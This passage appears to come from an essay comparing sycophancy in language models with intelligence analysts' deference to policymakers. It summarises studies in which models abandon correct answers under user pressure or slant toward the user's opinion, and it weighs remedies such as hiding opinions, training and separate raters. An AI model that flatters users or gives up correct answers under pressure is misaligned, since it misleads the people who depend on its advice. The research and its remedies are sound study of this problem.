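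One compromise is to give the model the facts of the user's situation but not the user's opinions. This would help, but the two are hard to separate. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, one model became more open to the user's opinion after receiving only demographic details. Facts such as age, education and income are also clues to what a person would like to hear.

### Training a model to resist

Developers who cannot keep the user's view out of a conversation can train the model to withstand it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues found that this training can damage a more valuable ability, that of updating rationally on evidence. They separated two reasons a model might change its answer: the user insists without giving a reason, or the user supplies evidence.

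Researchers tested four small open models on four sets of questions. Before any extra training, the models abandoned correct answers 17 to 74 per cent of the time on average when pressed without evidence, and corrected wrong answers 54 to 64 per cent of the time after reading a relevant note. The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Llama-3.1-8B gave way 33 percentage points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected itself after seeing evidence about 50 points less often. Training both skills at once helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two still did not improve together.

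The same connection appears in much stronger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models adopted a suggestion that contradicted their own answer, when half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 per cent of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 deferred less to users, but it also seldom accepted good corrections. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates. A low sycophancy score may therefore mean only that a model rarely changes its answer.

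Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that the trade-off between correcting wrong answers and giving up right ones depends partly on how much the model can write before it answers. Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions, then said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply before giving a final answer. With a limit of 96 tokens, or pieces of words, the model Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and gave up 8 per cent of its right ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent and gave up 14 per cent.

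Such a challenge is most useful when the adviser is often wrong. The model had initially answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly. With the longer limit, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers, a gain of 14.7 points, but changed 14 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, a loss of 9 points, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If the model had started at 90 per cent, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points.

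A model can also be prompted to consider a claim as if it were true, and again as if it were false, before it answers. In *SWAY* (2026), this prompt cut sycophancy to nearly zero, and the models still responded to factual evidence. The second result is essential because a model that always gave the same answer would also score near zero on sycophancy. On some questions, Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the user.

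Hiding the user's opinion avoids most of this trade-off because it changes the prompt, not the model. The prompt can still include the user's arguments. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same evidence either as a reference note or as something the user thought, and the models corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when it was attributed to the user. A model might therefore make better use of the user's argument if an intermediary passed it on without saying whose it was, though the experiment did not test this.

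### What carries over from human analysts

Investigators of the Iraq estimate had to ask analysts whether the president's known preference had affected them, and the analysts could honestly say no without knowing whether it had. A human analyst cannot forget the preference and start again, but researchers can ask a model the same question with the preference, with the opposite preference and with none. Any consistent difference between the answers is the effect of the preference. The test does not rely on the model's account of itself, which is useful because the introspective oversight research found that the influence often does not appear in a model's visible reasoning.

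*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used this method to compare models' independent evaluations of an opinion with their responses to the person who held it. When responding to that person, models that had partly agreed often moved to full agreement or took no position, an evasion also familiar in intelligence agencies.

A language model can infer a user's view from the wording of the prompt, stored memories and the general expectations it absorbed in training. The user can reword the prompt and delete the memories but cannot change the training. Many of the pressures that worried the agencies do not apply to a model, which has no colleagues to tell it what the boss thinks. The protections that Curlee and others propose for analysts have no direct counterpart either, because a model has no post or security clearance to lose.

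Asking several copies of a model does not replace a second opinion. Unlike agencies drafting an estimate, the copies cannot confer, but they had the same training and so are likely to have the same habits.

The experiments test whether a model agrees too readily, but they don't test for aims of its own, like those of the economists' analyst who shades her figures even when she cannot guess the policymaker's lean. A model with such an aim might give the same slanted answer whether or not it sees the user's opinion, and the comparison would not detect the slant. Parikh's other tests suggest that the recent models that agree less when a user adds "right?" have learned to react to the phrase and are not compensating.

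Some of the agencies' experience does apply to language models. Kent was right that an adviser needs to know what the decision is, so a user should describe the decision, the options and the circumstances, but leave out which option he favours. The British experiment supports withholding opinions, and the safety ratings support giving the circumstances. If the user cannot hide his preference, sounding open to disagreement probably still helps. In the Meta experiment, models went along with 34 per cent of the claims they should have challenged when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent when he seemed open to it.

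The advice to ask early also applies to language models, but for a different reason. People tend to defend a position they have already taken, as Tetlock's participants did, whereas the models mostly gave up correct answers too easily. With models, the harm comes from the user's commitment, as when Parikh's imaginary users said they had already decided. It is best to get the model's answer before stating any view and to keep that answer for comparison. Later answers may be better if the user has supplied evidence, but they also reflect any pressure that came with it.

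Hiding the preference does not remove the rewards for agreeing with it. Kent's remedy was to keep policymakers from controlling analysts' pay and promotion. The equivalent for a model is to keep its training scores from depending on the approval of the people it advises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest a way to do this. They propose that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Separate raters would hold that belief less often.

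They did not test this conjecture. The preference for agreement with false moral claims was large on Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions. That fits the conjecture, but the site differs from the other collections in many ways. A developer could test the conjecture by having one group write the prompts and rate the answers, having a second group rate the same answers, and training a model on each set of ratings.
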